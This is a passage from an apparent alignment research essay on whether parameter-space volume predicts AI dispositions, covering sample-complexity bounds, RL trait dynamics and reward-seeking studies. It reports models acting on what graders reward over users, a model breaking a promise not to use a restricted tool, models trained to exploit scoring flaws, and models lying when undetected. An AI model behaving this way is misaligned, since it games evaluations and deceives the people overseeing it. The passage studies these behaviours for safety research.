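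If a network on the list gives wrong answers to at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the probability that it fits $N$ independent examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The probability that any such network on the list fits them all is at most $2^B e^{-\varepsilon N}$. To keep this below a chosen failure probability $\delta$, we need

$$N \ge \frac{B\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

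The exact number of draws is random and depends on the data, so Buzaglo and colleagues replace $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $3\ln(2/\delta)$, which makes little difference when $B$ is large. Pakman and colleagues explain that a 2024 paper by their co-author Berchenko applies the same reasoning to the "naive algorithm", its term for a procedure equivalent to guess and check.

The table uses the version by Buzaglo and colleagues, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$. With this many examples, guess and check has at least a 99% chance of returning a network with an error rate below 1%.

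| Cost of the target in bits | Volume of the target | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10^{-6}$ | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-301}$ | 70,900 |
| 1,020 | $10^{-307}$ | 72,300 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-301{,}030}$ | 69.3 million |

Making the target a million times smaller, from 1,000 bits to 1,020, adds about 1,400 examples, or 2%. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of 1/volume, so a target can be extremely small and still need a manageable amount of data. But the number of random draws grows in proportion to $2^B$, so no one could run guess and check on a 1,000-bit target. The bound gives the amount of data that would be enough if something could sample the fitting networks by volume.

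The same paper also shows that, for a 1,000-bit target and 100,000 examples, networks with an error rate of 1% or more make up less than about $10^{-21}$ of the volume that fits the data, except in a similarly tiny fraction of possible training sets. If we can define a target by accuracy on familiar inputs, we can therefore prove that nearly all the volume that fits the data is good, without measuring any volume.

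### Finding the cost without measuring it

Using the bound requires a value for $B$. Buzaglo and colleagues get one by assuming that a small network, the *teacher*, follows the target rule. As in Madhow and Wang's proof, a larger network can contain a copy of the teacher, with the remaining units having no effect on the output.

For example, suppose each weight can take 256 values, including zero, and the teacher has 10 inputs, 3 hidden units, one output and no biases. A network with 100 hidden units copies it if 3 units have the teacher's 33 weights and the outgoing weights of the other 97 units are zero. This fixes 130 weights at 8 bits each and leaves the other 970 free, so specifying the target takes at most 1,040 bits. The bound then requires about 73,700 examples, compared with about 610,000 for a standard bound that counts all 1,100 of the larger network's weights.

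Nobody has a small network that is honest in the intended sense, so we can't use this method to measure how hard honesty is to reach. But the proof works for any way of drawing networks that doesn't depend on the training examples. We could use random changes to a pretrained model instead of random weights, as long as the fine-tuning examples didn't influence pretraining. We would then measure only the difficulty of adding the disposition to the pretrained model. If one random change in a million produced the disposition, 3,000 examples would be enough.

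Fine-tuning may need far fewer examples than the bound suggests. Gröger and colleagues got more than half of the full effect for several traits from eight examples each, although random search found almost none of those traits. The bound is a number of examples sufficient for random sampling, and gradient descent can need more or fewer.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The error rate $\varepsilon$ in the bound is an average over situations like those in training. Suppose a model could lie undetected in one of every 10,000 situations. A model that lied every time it could do so undetected would have an error rate of 0.01% from those lies, well within a 1% limit. To rule it out, we would have to set $\varepsilon$ below 0.0001, which raises the requirement for a 1,000-bit target from 70,900 examples to about 7.1 million. The answers in those examples would also have to be correct, which is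 hard to ensure if nobody can tell when the model is lying.

If a situation never occurs in training, no value of $\varepsilon$ covers it. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) focuses on "dangerous inputs", where a model has a real opportunity to go rogue successfully. Developers can't simply put a powerful model in such a situation to see what it does, so they have to infer this from its behavior in safer situations.

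Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of inference in agents whose training they controlled. They trained agents through over 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 environments that differed from the training ones. They found that salient features had an important influence on how the agents generalised. This suggests that salience might improve on volume as a predictor, since two features can fit the training data equally well while one is much easier to notice.

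### Measuring the wrong set

Calculating a conditional share also requires a way to decide which networks to count in the numerator. Suppose one in a million fitting networks has the intended disposition, and a test passes all of these along with one in a thousand of the others. The measured share would be about 0.1%, or 1,000 times too high, and about 999 of every 1,000 networks that passed would lack the disposition. A more precise volume estimate wouldn't correct this error, because it would still measure the set of networks that pass the test.

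The usual solution is a harder test, but some dispositions produce the same behavior on every test developers can run. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intended and one whose goal is a high score will give the same answers whenever the scoring rewards the intended answers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that fit training as well as possible. If there are as many of these motivations as that suggests, a test would have to distinguish the intended disposition from all of them.

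The essay says that techniques such as *inoculation prompting*, which tells a model during training that some unwanted behavior is acceptable in that context, can help good motivations fit training nearly as well as their rivals. Such techniques change which dispositions training rewards, rather than searching for a small target among a fixed set of rivals.

### Reinforcement learning and behaviors that start out rare

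Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so the training data change as the model changes, and training can't directly reward a behavior the model never tries. A disposition could occupy most of the high-reward volume and still be out of reach if the model never does anything that would lead training there.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how behaviors spread under GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. An answer's *advantage* is how far its reward is above the group's average, measured in standard deviations. If a behavior appears in a fraction $\pi$ of answers and those answers have an average advantage of $\bar{A}$, each batch changes the behavior's log-weight by

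$$\Delta\theta = c\,\pi\,\bar{A}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training setup. A higher log-weight makes the behavior more likely. If answers with the behavior score $g$ standard deviations higher than the rest, then $\bar{A} = (1-\pi)g$, because advantages average to zero over the group. The change is therefore $c\,\pi(1-\pi)\,g$.

This makes rare behaviors spread very slowly, since the model seldom produces an answer that training can strengthen. With $c$ and $g$ fixed, going from one answer in a million to half of all answers takes about 9,000 times as many batches as going from 1% to half. If training sampled by volume, raising a disposition's share from one in a million to half would take only about three times as much evidence as raising it from 1% to half (20 bits versus 6.6).

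The Beam developers compared the formula's predictions with the actual gains in 318 training runs. A behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict the changes, and adding its advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. Neither quantity is a volume, which is a share of possible networks. The frequency is the share of one model's answers that show the behavior.

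A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

where $z$ is how strongly an answer shows a trait, $\bar z$ is its average, and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability.

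Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and flattery appears in 50% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, or 35% overall. Training rewards only correctness and raises the share of correct answers to 90%. If nothing else changes, flattery rises to 47% because it was more common in correct answers. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

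### Learning what the grader wants

The clearest evidence on dispositions under reinforcement learning comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI. They studied whether models come to act on what they believe their *grader* rewards. The grader is whatever scores the models' answers.

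In one example, researchers asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If $f$ is the style, the *grader gap* is

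$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the other authority wants it}$$

A large positive gap means that the model usually follows the grader when the authorities conflict. The conflict matters because a model that learned only about the grader might use the style just because it appeared so often in the training data, or because the model inferred that the user wanted it too.

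Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and left out safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to instructions in general.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then was given a task it could complete only with that tool. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the percentage of cases in which the model broke its promise.

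| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards completing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If developers had tested only the copies that believed the grader favored honesty, the late model would have looked more honest than the earlier one. A volume estimate based on the same test would have counted the late model as a success.

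They also checked the method on models with known dispositions. A model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model with similar training changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression of how deeply it had learned to cheat.

The result doesn't seem to hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward, at least by this measure, and the details of training probably matter.

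One such detail may be how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking with habits that earn reward without the model thinking about reward. Suppose each habit works in only one environment, while reward-seeking works in all of them. If reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than each habit, 1,000 environments could strengthen it as much in total as one environment strengthens its own habit. With enough variety, reward-seeking can win in the toy model even if it starts out very unlikely.

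Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each pressure. Van der Weij and colleagues consider it crucial to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several models and training setups.

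None of these studies measured volume, so they don't rule out that it influences reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking networks might also make up a growing share of the networks that do well as the training tasks become more varied. But in these studies, quantities that are much easier to measure than volume can predict or explain changes in dispositions. A volume estimate would have to improve on those predictions to be useful.

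### A study that could test the conversion

Researchers could test whether volume predicts dispositions using models with known dispositions and equal abilities. Højmark and colleagues have already made suitable models by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to be sycophantic toward the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, their method correctly identified which authority each version favored.

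A study could use the user and the grader as a pair:

1. Collect *shared tasks*, on which the user and the grader want the same answer, and *separating tasks*, on which they want different answers.
2. Fine-tune several copies of one model to please the user and several others to please the grader. Keep pairs that have equal loss on the shared tasks and equal scores on tests of ability.
3. Estimate the volume around each copy on the shared tasks with several methods, such as measured radii, the local learning coefficient and tolerance to noise. Estimate the ratio directly too, if the sampler works.
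4. Record which disposition each method predicts.
5. Go back to the original model and train it only on the shared tasks, with 50 different random seeds. Use the separating tasks to count how many runs produce each disposition.

One pair of dispositions wouldn't be enough. Local volumes usually differ by so many orders of magnitude that each method would predict the same disposition in all 50 runs, and it would have a 50% chance of being right by luck. With 30 unrelated pairs, a method that only guessed would get 20 or more right about 5% of the time. Testing 30 pairs would take 1,500 fine-tuning runs, which is practical with small adapters.

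The study could also test the size of the predicted gap. Researchers would add separating tasks to the training data a few at a time, each paired with the less common disposition's answer. Each task provides evidence equal to the difference between the two models' losses on it, measured in bits. If a method estimates a gap of 20 bits, and training produces each disposition with probability proportional to its volume, about 20 bits of evidence should make the two dispositions equally likely. A method that estimated a gap of 700 bits when 20 were enough might still rank dispositions correctly, but its numbers would be useless as a measure of difficulty.

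The proposed study would also have to test volume against simpler predictors, such as how often the original model already sides with the user. Soligo and colleagues' comparison of general and narrow misalignment came close to such a study, but the general version also had a lower loss on the training data, which could explain why training favored it even if volume had no effect. The proposed study would avoid this problem by matching the losses.

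Repeating the last step with reinforcement learning would further distinguish the explanations. Both dispositions earn the same reward on the shared tasks, so $g$ is zero and the Beam formula predicts no systematic change in how common each is. If training followed volume instead, the disposition with more volume would become more common, whichever one was more common at the start.

A success would apply most directly to dispositions that researchers can create and recognize. Models deliberately trained to please a grader may also occupy different parts of parameter space from models that learn to do so on their own. Researchers could check this by measuring the volumes again around the networks from step 5, whose dispositions arose without direct training, and seeing whether the predictions stay the same.
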